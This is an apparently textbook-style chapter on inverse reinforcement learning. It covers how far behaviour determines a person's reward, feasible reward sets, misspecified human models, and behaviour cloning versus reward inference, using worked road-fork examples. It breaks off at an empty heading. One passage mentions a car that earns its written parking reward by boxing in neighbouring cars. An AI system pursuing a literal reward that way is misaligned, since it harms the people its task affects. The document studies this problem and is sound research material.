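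A deadline can replace a second environment. Kim and colleagues proved this in 2021 for actions whose outcomes are certain and a reward that doesn't change over time, and Cao and colleagues extended it to uncertain outcomes with a known final reward. As the deadline approaches, fewer future steps affect the choice. A driver with one step left can set out but won't have time to enjoy the beach or the park. Under the destination reward they therefore take each road equally often, while under the road reward they still go left 88% of the time.

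The analyst has to see the driver at the starting point with one step left. That never happens in the original example because everyone leaves on the first step. Letting drivers wait there would be enough. When every action has a certain outcome, the theorem holds if the person can stay at the start and the deadline leaves at least one step more than it takes to reach the furthest state, which is three steps here.

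In some environments, behaviour can't determine the reward, however late the deadline. For example, a chess knight lands on a square of the opposite colour at every move, so adding a reward of $1$ on white squares and $-1/\gamma$ on black ones, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, never changes its choices.

### Choosing the tasks

A researcher who can design the environments needs very few of them. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that if the researcher can impose any dynamics on a fixed set of states and actions, the number of experiments needed to recover the reward as fully as theory allows grows only logarithmically.

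*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) gives a simple procedure that varies an added reward instead. The person has an unknown reward between −1 and 1 for each state, and the researcher adds a known amount to it. From each state, the person can stay or move to a reference state worth 0. If they stay, their own reward plus the added amount must be at least 0. The researcher then adjusts the amount and asks for another demonstration, halving the range of possible rewards each time. Each demonstration shows what the person would do from every state, so seven are enough to find all the rewards to within 0.01. The added amounts are in known units, so they also determine the scale of the person's rewards, even though the person always behaves optimally.

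Researchers can seldom choose the tasks in practice, so Amin and colleagues also analysed an agent that faces tasks in any order, even the worst possible one. The agent keeps a region of possible rewards and acts on the reward at its centre. Whenever it does noticeably worse than the person would, the person demonstrates the right behaviour, and the agent discards the part of the region that the demonstration contradicts. With $d$ unknown weights and a tolerated loss of $\varepsilon$, the agent makes at most on the order of $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$ mistakes. It may never learn the whole reward. If the same task comes up every day, for example, the agent will get only one demonstration, which is enough for it to do that task well.

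Larian and colleagues compared types of feedback and found that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. Their teaching algorithm first picks environments that rule out different rewards, then picks the feedback to give in each. In new environments, agents taught this way had lower regret than agents whose teacher used the same budget without selecting for information.

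In games, each player's reward has this ambiguity. The players' behaviour may even be consistent with both a cooperative game and a zero-sum one, according to *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026). The paper's method puts the other player in a variety of environments and tries to learn only the part of the reward that matters for strategy.

### Assuming part of the answer

Economists usually have records from one environment and can't change it, so they assume they already know the rewards of some actions, called *anchor actions*. One anchor action in each of the $n$ states gives them $n$ known rewards, exactly as many numbers as behaviour leaves undetermined.

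Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in instalments. The anchor is quitting, which pays 0 and ends the decision process. Suppose 80% of readers carry on at chapter 1, 50% carry on at chapter 2, and $\gamma=0.9$ (these numbers are only for illustration). Since quitting is worth 0, the value of any chapter's starting point is minus the logarithm of the share who quit there:

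1. Arriving at chapter 2 is worth $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$.
2. Reading chapter 1, with everything that follows, is worth $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$.
3. Chapter 1 itself is therefore worth $1.39 - 0.9 \times 0.69 = 0.76$.

The anchor lets the analyst separate the pleasure of a chapter from the wish to find out what happens next. If the anchor is wrong, the model fits just as well, so no amount of data from the original series would reveal the error, but its predictions can fail. Suppose quitting actually brings 0.5 points of relief that finishing the story doesn't. The true reward for chapter 1 is then 0.81. If the publisher ended the story after chapter 1, the anchored model would predict that 68% of readers would read it, while the true figure would be 58%.

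Restricting the form of the reward also adds information. A reward with few features has few unknowns, although the features still have to vary in the right way. AIRL's recovery theorem requires the reward to depend only on the state. In the road example, that restriction rules out the road reward, because a state-only reward can't differ between two actions taken from the same starting point.

### Keeping every reward that fits

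A more cautious method is to report all the rewards that fit the behaviour, which researchers call the *feasible reward set*. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to several imperfect demonstrators. The analyst states an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy. The method keeps only the rewards for which every demonstrator's loss is within its limit.

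Suppose that only the beach and the park give any reward, and that their rewards are scaled to add up to 1. The true rewards are then 0.625 for the beach and 0.375 for the park. An expert who always goes left shows that the beach is worth at least 0.5. A novice who always goes right, and who loses at most 0.25 per trip, shows that the beach is worth at most 0.625, which the expert's behaviour could not show. The feasible set for the beach's reward therefore runs from 0.5 to 0.625.

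Adding demonstrators never enlarges the set of possible rewards. A new demonstrator is certain to shrink it if they spend enough time, relative to the limit on their losses, on states and actions that nobody else tried. If some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal and has a low average limit, the truly best policy is nearly optimal under every remaining reward. Kim and colleagues also constructed cases where their method achieves this and maximum-entropy IRL doesn't, partly because fitting by likelihood tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often.

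The feasible set still contains constant rewards (in the example, 0.5 for each place), so a program needs an extra rule to pick a useful reward. The analyst also has to know the limits. If they declared that the novice loses at most 0.1, the beach's reward could be no more than 0.55, which would exclude the true reward.

### What comparisons settle

As at the fork with the hill, asking people to compare whole trips reveals no more about the reward than watching them drive, because the left trip is 2 points better under both rewards. Asking them to compare only the drives, without the arrival, can distinguish the two rewards, because they will split evenly under the destination reward and choose the left road 88% of the time under the road reward.

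Skalse and colleagues worked out what comparisons leave open with unlimited data:

| What people compare | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Parts of trajectories, with Bradley-Terry errors | Only the reward of impossible transitions |
| Complete trajectories from a starting state, with Bradley-Terry errors | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and the reward of unreachable transitions |
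| Parts of trajectories, without errors | The scale, sometimes more, and the reward of impossible transitions |
| Gambles over complete trajectories, without errors | The scale, the same kind of shaping, and the reward of unreachable transitions |

The result in the first row is strong, but it depends on comparing very short pieces, including a single step against nothing at all, and on people's errors following the formula exactly. The errors show the size of each difference, and without them people give only an order. If they rank the beach above the park and the park above staying at home, we still don't know whether they would choose the park over a coin toss between the beach and home. They would choose the park if the values were 5, 3 and 0, but the coin toss if the values were 5, 2 and 0. In an environment with chance events, error-free comparisons of certain outcomes may therefore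 not be enough to find the best policy.

Even the first row doesn't fully cover the road swap. If the reward can depend on the combination of road and destination, "left road to the park" was impossible before the swap, so its reward is undetermined. The researcher must assume that such combinations don't matter, or get data that include them. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity when each resolves some that the other leaves. They add that most sources leave similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, so new environments may help more than new kinds of question.

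### What a written reward settles

A written reward has none of this ambiguity. The program returns a definite number for every case its rules cover, including roads nobody has taken and layouts that don't exist yet. But it may reward the wrong thing. A designer who knows that the left road goes to the beach might write "5 points for turning left" as a shorthand. This is the road reward again, but now the user has no set of alternative rewards from which to see that it might fail.

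Amin and colleagues give the example of a car that can earn its reward for parallel parking while boxing in the cars on either side. Their method treats the written reward as only part of the objective and uses demonstrations to learn the courtesy the designer left out.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

If an agent will work in the same environment as the people it learned from, with the same discount factor, the ambiguity usually does no harm. Under the two softmax models, every reward that fits the people's behaviour gives the same ranking of policies. For example, if the roads don't change, a route planner can assign the reward to the road or to the beach without affecting its choice of route.

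Optimal behaviour gives a weaker guarantee, even when the person uses every tied option. All the rewards that fit the behaviour have the same best policies, but they may rank the other policies differently. That ranking can matter because, as Skalse and colleagues note, reinforcement learning in practice often fails to find the best policy.

After some changes, the destination reward and the road reward still lead to the same prediction. If the city charges a 3-point toll on the left road, the total for that route falls from 5 to 2 under both rewards, so drivers would take the right road. The totals still match because adding a known payment leaves the shaping terms intact. However, this prediction requires knowing the scale of the reward. If we know only that drivers always prefer the beach, the beach might be worth 10 points and the park 6, in which case drivers would pay the toll and go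 left.

The leftover constant is harmless when every trajectory has the same length, or when the agent keeps receiving it after the task ends. Otherwise, it can change what the agent does. For example, a robot that receives an extra point for every step until it finishes has a reason to finish late.

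## What happens when the model of the person is wrong

The ambiguity described so far remains even when the behavioural model is correct, but a wrong model can also rule out the true reward, leaving only incorrect rewards that fit the person's behaviour.

At the fork with the hill, the 73% of trips by the flat Route B, together with a time weight of 0.25, implied that drivers mind a hill as much as 8 extra minutes. That estimate assumed that every driver knew about both routes. Suppose instead that half of them have never heard of Route A, the shorter road over the hill. Those drivers always take B, so the 27% of trips by A all come from the informed half. Among informed drivers, then, 54% take A and 46% take B:

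$$w_{\text{hill}} - 4\,w_{\text{time}} = \log\frac{0.46}{0.54} = -0.16$$

With a time weight of 0.25, the hill weight is $1 - 0.16 = 0.84$, so a hill is only as bad as $0.84/0.25 \approx 3.4$ minutes.

Both accounts reproduce the 73% exactly, so recording more trips at this fork won't show which is right. But if the city puts up a sign for Route A, the first account predicts that 27% of drivers will take it and the second predicts 54%. The inferred hill cost depends on how many drivers the analyst thinks are uninformed:

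| Drivers who don't know about Route A | Minutes a driver would spend to avoid one hill |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 |
| 10% | 7.4 |
| 25% | 6.3 |
| 50% | 3.4 |
| 65% | −0.9 (drivers like hills) |

### Mistakes that look like preferences

Steinhardt and Evans give several examples of this problem. Someone walks to a café that has already closed. If the model assumes they knew it was closed, it will infer that they wanted a walk rather than a coffee. Someone else takes a drug widely known not to work, perhaps because they believe in it, picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects. A third person keeps forgetting their passwords, and a program that records their keystrokes may infer that they like resetting them.

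Steinhardt and Evans's most detailed example is Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. They fixed the effort of the task at 1 and used IRL to estimate how much she valued finishing it. One version assumed that Alice was rational apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it gave a very high probability that finishing was worth less to her than the effort. When she did the work on day nine, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because under this model the whole sequence now looked like noise.

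The other version allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, which is steep over the next day or so and much shallower after that. If Alice gives tomorrow's effort half the weight of today's, starting tomorrow always looks better to her until the last day. This version never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

Predicting a person's actions accurately is weak evidence that the inferred reward is right. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring tasks predicts 99% of their actions correctly. A model with the right goal but a few small errors about how the task leads to that goal may predict fewer.

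A model can also go wrong by leaving something out. *Data for IRL* describes an experiment in which an agent had to fetch a key from one corner before it could open a chest in another, but the recorded states didn't include whether it had the key. Maximum-entropy IRL put a reward somewhere along the path. The maximum causal entropy version did much better.

### Why simplicity doesn't separate wants from mistakes

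It would be convenient to learn the reward and the person's biases together from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour can't separate them, even with a preference for simple explanations. Here are four explanations of a driver who always takes Route B:

| What the driver wants | How the driver chooses |
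|---|---|
| Short, flat trips | Picks the best option |
| Long, hilly trips | Picks the worst option |
| Nothing in particular (all rewards are zero) | Takes B whatever the rewards are |
| To take B (1 for B, 0 for anything else) | Picks the highest immediate reward |

The argument goes like this:

1. Behaviour comes from a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward into a policy: $p(R) = \pi$. The planner contains all of the person's skill and all of their biases.
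2. We observe only $\pi$. For every possible reward, there is some planner that produces $\pi$ from it, so behaviour alone rules out no reward at all.
3. The natural response is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair.
4. If $(p, R)$ explains the behaviour, so does $(-p, -R)$, where the planner $-p$ does with any reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Two minus signs add almost nothing to a program, so a person's reward and its exact opposite are about equally simple.
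5. A short program can build the last two explanations in the table directly from $\pi$, so they are close to the simplest possible. A realistic account would need much more detail, such as why irrelevant numbers sway people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. It is therefore probably longer.

A preference for simplicity can't distinguish the true reward from its negative, and it may favour explanations that are plainly wrong. Without some assumption about the planner, there is always a reward consistent with the behaviour for which an agent's regret is at least half the largest possible, whatever the agent does. Watching the person in more environments resolves much of the ambiguity when the model is correct, but it doesn't help here, because a driver who wants long, hilly trips and always picks the worst option will look like a sensible driver in every city.

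Step 5 is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann state it only as a conjecture. Simplicity also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest program. They restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like changing a sign take little code.

The more important reply is that we can start with assumptions. People regularly judge what others want and when they make mistakes, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share beliefs, which can't come from observation alone, about what counts as a sensible want or a mistake. They call these beliefs *normative assumptions*.

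A weak assumption rules out the perverse driver. Kim and colleagues limit each demonstrator's losses, and someone who always picks the worst option would exceed any modest limit of this kind. But the last two explanations in the table remain possible, because a driver with either of those rewards loses nothing by taking B. Ruling them out requires further assumptions about what people can plausibly want, or observations of behaviour in tasks where the reward is already known.

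Asking the driver what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because their answers are also behaviour and someone still has to decide how far to trust them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions.

### Unlimited data and computing power

Christiano makes a related argument that doesn't rely on perverse planners. In his "easy goal inference problem", we have unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and the task is to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano says this problem remains wide open.

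A perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces everything they do, including their mistakes, so the usual machine learning standard, that a more accurate model is a better one, no longer helps. To do better than the person, a machine has to discard the mistaken parts of their behaviour, and only the model of their mistakes specifies which parts those are. Asking what the human brain is optimising does not help either, because the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success.

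Christiano thinks simple error models are good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. In the fork example, an analyst who suspects that some drivers don't know about Route A can run a survey, but listing everything a mayor might be wrong about is much harder.

### How much error a model can tolerate

If no model of a person will ever be perfect, it matters whether a nearly right model gives a nearly right reward. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set the question up as follows. Let $g$ be the person's true behavioural model, $f$ the one the analyst assumes, and $R^*$ the true reward. With unlimited data, the analyst finds a reward $R_h$ for which $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$. The assumed model is robust to the error if every such $R_h$ is close enough to $R^*$. In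 the 2023 paper, "close enough" means having the same best policies or, more strictly, ranking all policies the same way:

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes the best actions most often | Only a wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on entropy |
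| Optimal | None | None |

The first entry is the most encouraging. In symbols, the condition is that in every state

$$\arg\max_a \pi(a \mid s) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

and that the person takes every action at least occasionally. At the fork, the Boltzmann-rational model finds the right route as long as fewer than 46% of drivers are unaware of A, even though it overestimates the hill weight. Above 46%, most informed drivers take A, so A is the better route but B is still the more common one, and the model picks the wrong route.

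The tolerance for a wrong $\beta$ doesn't extend to a $\beta$ that differs from one fork to another.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance $d$ between rewards. To compute it, they take the smallest reward that potential shaping and S′-redistribution can turn each one into, scale both results to length 1, and halve the distance between them. A distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies the same way, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite ways. The main condition for a model to be $\varepsilon$-robust is then

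$$f(R_1) = g(R_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; d(R_1, R_2) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for all } R_1, R_2$$

They proved three negative results:

- **Small changes in behaviour.** If the assumed model is continuous, as both softmax models are, no limit on the change in the policy guarantees any $\varepsilon$ below 1.
- **A wrong discount factor.** If potential shaping leaves the model's predictions unchanged and $\gamma_1 \ne \gamma_2$, then $f_{\gamma_1}$ is not $\varepsilon$-robust to $f_{\gamma_2}$ for any $\varepsilon < 0.5$. The only exception is an environment in which actions make no difference to what happens next.
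- **Wrong transition dynamics.** The same holds for any two different sets of transition probabilities if S′-redistribution leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

The last two results hold for all three standard models, however close the two values are. The theorem shows that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee nearly correct policies, contrary to what Skalse and Abate had presumed in their earlier 2023 paper.

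The first result is easiest to see with near-ties. If B is 0.01 points better than A, a Boltzmann-rational driver with $\beta = 1$ chooses B on 50.25% of trips. If B is 0.01 points worse, the driver chooses it on 49.75%. A change of half a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred preference. This hardly matters if drivers choose almost evenly because they don't care which option they take, but it matters a lot if they do care and choose carelessly.

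For the discount factor, suppose a driver with $\gamma = 0.9$ prefers the right-hand road because it earns 5 points more straight away. An analyst who assumes $\gamma = 0.89$ could explain this with a penalty of 895 points now on the left road and 1,000 points one step later on the right, since $-0.89 \times 1{,}000 + 895 = 5$. With the driver's real discount factor, the same penalties favour the left road by 5 points. (An analyst who also plans with 0.89, in the same environment, still goes right, because the two errors cancel.)

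These results, like the earlier theorem about changed dynamics, allow absurd rewards. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of the negative results, provided that the restricted set still includes the true reward.

### A more hopeful result

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found that when actions are continuous, the inferred reward can, in the worst case, be very wrong even if the person's true behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model. Their construction is contrived, because the person deviates slightly from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data.

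They then proved that the error is limited under two assumptions. One reward must fit the data best, and both the true and the assumed behaviour must be *strongly log-concave* in the reward weights. Roughly, this means that if raising a weight makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. If $\theta^*$ are the true weights, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one, then

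$$E\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,E\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\right]$$

where $c$ measures how strong the log-concavity is. Halving the error in the human model halves the limit on the squared error in the weights.

For a person whose discount factor is $\gamma^*$ when the analyst assumes $\tilde\gamma$, Hong and colleagues showed that the divergence on the right is at most

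$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the limit is 3.6. This is very loose, since the divergence between a 73/27 split and an even one is only 0.11. The formula is more useful for showing that the error shrinks steadily as the model improves.

Hong and colleagues tested whether small errors in the model of a person cause large errors in the inferred reward. They used three small grid worlds where moves had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction, with simulated people who underestimated that risk or were short-sighted. They also collected trajectories from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues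 trained a model to imitate the players, then changed the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards that imitation. The reward error fell as the assumed model improved, and no small model error caused a large reward error.

These results are compatible with the negative theorems because the two consider different sets of possible rewards. In each of Hong and colleagues' tests, the unknown reward was one number, such as the position of the landing pad, so it could not include penalties of 895 and 1,000 that cancel. The same holds in the fork example once the time weight is known, since the hill cost drops only from 8 to 7.4 minutes when 10% of drivers are uninformed. Skalse and Abate object that in most real problems several rewards fit equally well, and that it is unclear how often log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where it fails.

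### Biased people and missing options

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with known biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They used 20 random environments, each with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible rewards, and computed the exact probability of each reward after up to 30 recorded steps. Assuming that a systematically biased person made only random errors could give a worse result than ignoring the demonstrations. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength gave better results than assuming random errors.

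When the program had the correct model, every kind of bias except one based on how people weigh gains and losses made the reward easier to infer, at some strength, than perfect rationality did (p < 0.001). Chan and colleagues explain this with the example of a car that has to merge. A far-sighted driver merges in the same way however much they like speed, but a short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if they like speed, so the program can infer the preference from that mistake.

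Drivers who don't know about Route A may plan perfectly well, but the analyst is wrong about their choice set, the options they were choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapper is the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper saw the cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy wrappers, high prices and fewer peanuts.

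Freedman and colleagues tested five kinds of wrong choice set on four 20-by-20 grids containing lava, with 24 cases of each kind. The median regret was zero for all five, so the robot usually behaved as well as it would have with the right choice set. They also proved that if the person would make the same choice from either set, and each set is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's, the harm and benefit of using the wrong set cancel on average.

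The exceptions were severe. In one test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and all of those went through lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava. Its regret was 0.666, on a scale where reaching the goal was worth 2. The worst cases arose when the person didn't have the best option and the person and the robot each considered options that the other didn't. The robot then sees someone pick the better of two bad routes, infers that they prefer it to several good ones, and learns the opposite of what they want.

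### Learning the human model from data

Another approach is to learn how people act on a reward by collecting their behaviour in tasks where the reward is known. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), they trained a neural network to predict a person's policy from a known reward. To infer the reward behind a new policy, the program adjusted the reward until the network's prediction matched that policy. The method worked only in environments small enough to list every state. Shah's team also tried to learn biases without known rewards, starting from the assumption that people are nearly rational. According to Hong and colleagues, they concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

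Schwarzer and colleagues skip the human model and train a network to go straight from behaviour to reward. One part, $F$, summarises $N$ trajectories, and another, $G$, uses that summary to predict the reward of any state $s$. Training minimises the average of

$$\left(G\big(s, F(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N)\big) - R(s)\right)^2$$

over many tasks with known rewards. The behaviour can be clumsy, biased or even a gesture, as long as people behave in the same way in training and in use. Schwarzer and colleagues proved that with enough data the method makes the best possible inference from the behaviour it sees. It came close to the maximum score on Shah's benchmark, and it also worked on simulated robot-arm tasks.

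Knowing a person's reward makes it possible to choose between the explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann showed fit behaviour equally well. For example, a person told to reach a red square who walks towards it is evidently not trying to avoid it. But this approach assumes that people behave in the same way when their reward is known as when it has to be inferred. The easiest way to know someone's reward is to assign it, and people may make different mistakes when they follow an experimenter's instructions than when they pursue their own aims.

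### Whether the rivals escape

Comparisons avoid the problem of unknown routes, but the analyst still needs a model of how people judge. The usual Bradley-Terry model assumes that people compare clips by adding up the reward in each. In 2022, Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available.

Suppose the true weights are 0.25 per minute and 2 per hill, and people watch two five-minute clips that both start at the fork. In one, the car drives over the hill on Route A. In the other, it circles a flat roundabout. The total reward is −3.25 for the hill clip and −1.25 for the roundabout clip, so the usual model predicts that 88% of people will prefer the roundabout. If people judge by regret instead, 56% will prefer the hill, because taking Route A loses 1 point compared with B, while circling for five minutes before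 taking B loses 1.25. Since the clips are equally long, an analyst who assumes that people add up rewards will conclude that they slightly like hills.

The other methods avoid some of these errors. Behaviour cloning needs no model of the person, but it copies the uninformed drivers along with the informed ones. Taking a written reward literally doesn't need a model of the person either, while inverse reward design assumes a model of the designer.

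Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *Cooperative IRL* in 2016. It treats the person and the robot as two players who share one reward, which only the person knows at the start. A person who knows they are teaching should then choose demonstrations partly for how much the robot will learn from them, and these may differ from the best behaviour for the task.

Suppose a car has to learn whether its owner minds a hill as much as 8 extra minutes of driving or as much as 20. At the fork, B is the better route for either kind of owner, so the car learns nothing from an ordinary trip. If the owner and the car have agreed to treat the trip as a lesson, the 8-minute owner can take the hill instead, losing the equivalent of 4 minutes. If the car later has to choose between a hill and a 12-minute detour, it will correctly take the hill. That saves the owner the equivalent of 4 minutes each time,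 so after two such trips the owner has saved more than the lesson lost.

This only works if the car treats the trip as a lesson. A car that assumes ordinary optimal driving will infer that its owner dislikes a hill less than 4 extra minutes of driving, and will then drive over a hill to save 6 minutes.

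## Whether inferring a reward works better than copying the behaviour

Behaviour cloning uses the same demonstrations as IRL without inferring a reward, so it needs no planning and no practice runs. If it produces equally good behaviour, anyone who only wants the behaviour has little reason to use IRL.

Training looks for the policy that makes the expert's recorded actions most probable, which means maximising

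$$\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next word fragment. Researchers call training the model to copy behaviour in this setting supervised fine-tuning.

In a fixed environment, a cloned policy already provides most of what a reward would. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, if the expert follows a softmax rule, the logarithm of the policy's probabilities can serve as a reward for comparing any two policies. AIRL's discriminator learns the same logarithms. The exact reward matters when the discount factor or the dynamics change, as the dynamics did for the ant with two disabled legs. When nothing changes, IRL is worth using over cloning only if it handles mistakes better or learns more from a limited number of demonstrations.

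### Small mistakes that grow

A cloned policy learns only from states the expert visited. Suppose it makes a mistake on one step in 1,000 while it is on the road, and each mistake takes it off the road. The expert never left the road, so the recordings contain nothing about getting back. These are the expected numbers of bad steps:

| | 100-step trip | 200-step trip |
|---|---|---|
| The policy returns to the road immediately | 0.1 | 0.2 |
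| The policy never returns | 4.9 | 18.8 |

In the bottom row, doubling the length of the trip nearly quadruples the harm. This *compounding error* occurs because a longer trip gives the policy more chances to leave the road and more time to spend off it.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bound. Suppose a task has $T$ steps and each step costs at most 1. If the cloned policy $\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi_E$ on a share $\varepsilon$ of the states the expert visits, the total expected cost $J$ satisfies

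$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + T^2\varepsilon$$

For the policy above, the extra cost is at most 10 on the shorter trip and 40 on the longer one. In some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of $T$.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Clone the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the cloned policy and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
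4. Add the answers to the data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

The extra cost is then roughly $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the states the learner visits and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could get the car back on the road in a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$. If the car has gone over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's.

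Compounding error is a reason to let the policy practise, but not necessarily to infer a reward, since DAgger reduces it without learning one. DAgger's drawback is that an expert has to keep saying what to do in situations they would never have got into. IRL methods such as GAIL let the policy practise without the expert, because the learned reward scores its attempts.

### When cloning is enough

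The classical bound takes the error rate as given and doesn't address how small training can make it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) examined this in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* and found that cloning does much better than its reputation suggests.

Intuitively, longer trips also provide more evidence. Fifty trips of 100 steps contain 5,000 of the expert's choices, and a policy that goes wrong at random on 1% of them would disagree with the expert about 50 times. Fifty trips of 200 steps contain 10,000 choices, so they can reveal an error rate half as large. Doubling $T$ multiplies $T^2$ by four but halves the $\varepsilon$ that remains after training, so the policy's shortfall relative to the expert only doubles. Errors confined to a rare kind of trip are harder to notice, but they affect only those trips.

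Foster and colleagues proved that cloning with the logarithmic loss above has a regret, measured against the expert, of at most about

$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, and $R$ is the largest total reward a trajectory can earn. If the total reward is capped, the length of the task drops out entirely. If every step can earn up to 1 point, $R=T$ and the regret grows in proportion to $T$, which is what DAgger achieves when mistakes are recoverable.

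The result requires that the candidate policies include the expert's own policy, that the expert always take the same action in the same state, and that one rule cover every time step. If the learner fits a separate rule for each step, the squared growth returns. It can also return when the expert acts partly at random, unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues varied the length of the task and scaled the rewards to match. As the task got longer, the cloned policy's regret stayed flat for the robot and fell slightly for the game. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning, and a neural network can presumably copy such a policy more exactly than it could copy a person. Foster and colleagues accept that cloning is probably unstable in some practical settings, and say that existing theory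 is too coarse to explain when.

Copying an expert's behaviour is likely to be difficult when the learner can't represent the expert's policy. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) studies a learner that can represent the value of each action to the expert, but not necessarily the expert's policy. Demonstrations alone are not enough for this learner, but a method that also interacts with the environment has a guarantee.

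### Why a detour through a reward could help

The question is harder to answer for language models. Compounding error matters because a policy can learn through practice to recover from its mistakes, but a model that can only add words has no obvious way to take a mistake back. A reward model also can't contain more information about people's wishes than the data it was trained on. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) therefore asked, in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, why training a reward model first so often beats training the policy directly.

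They first proved that inferring a reward and then optimising it leads to the same policy as training the policy directly on the data, provided that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the optimum at every stage. They proved a similar result for a method that trains a model to prefer demonstrations to its own answers. In its simplest form, the method's average update is identical to that of supervised fine-tuning.

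In practice, the two approaches gave different results. Swamy and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train two versions of a model that summarises Reddit posts. One version trained on people's comparisons of summaries. The other generated 25 new summaries of each post, ranked them with a reward model learned from the same comparisons, and trained on the best and the worst. The version with the reward model won 10 to 12 percentage points more often across a range of dataset sizes. Nearly tripling the number of posts used for the new summaries added almost nothing, so the amount of training data doesn't explain the gap.

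Their preferred explanation is that judging behaviour is often simpler than producing it. A learner can infer a reward for a maze from seeing that people prefer paths that reach the exit without going through walls, but to learn the policy directly it needs evidence about which way to turn in every square. If training finds simple reward functions more easily than complicated ones, the reward model narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Ng and Russell's argument that a reward is a more compact description than a policy is an early form of this idea.

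The explanation predicts that the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as doing, and Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- **Two-word summaries.** With so little to write, choosing the words is hardly harder than judging them. The reward model improved the win rate by about 1 point at most.
- **Matching a reference.** The score counted how many words of a summary appeared, in order, in a summary written by a person. A reward model would have to know the reference for each post, and anyone who knew it could simply copy it out. The reward model gave no improvement.

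Two-word summaries leave less room for any improvement, which weakens that test. The other test is stronger because a further round of direct training raised the score slightly, so the policy hadn't reached its limit. All of these experiments used comparisons, so their relevance to demonstrations depends on the mathematics the two share. If the explanation is right, the advantage should also disappear with unlimited data.

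### A small inferred reward after cloning

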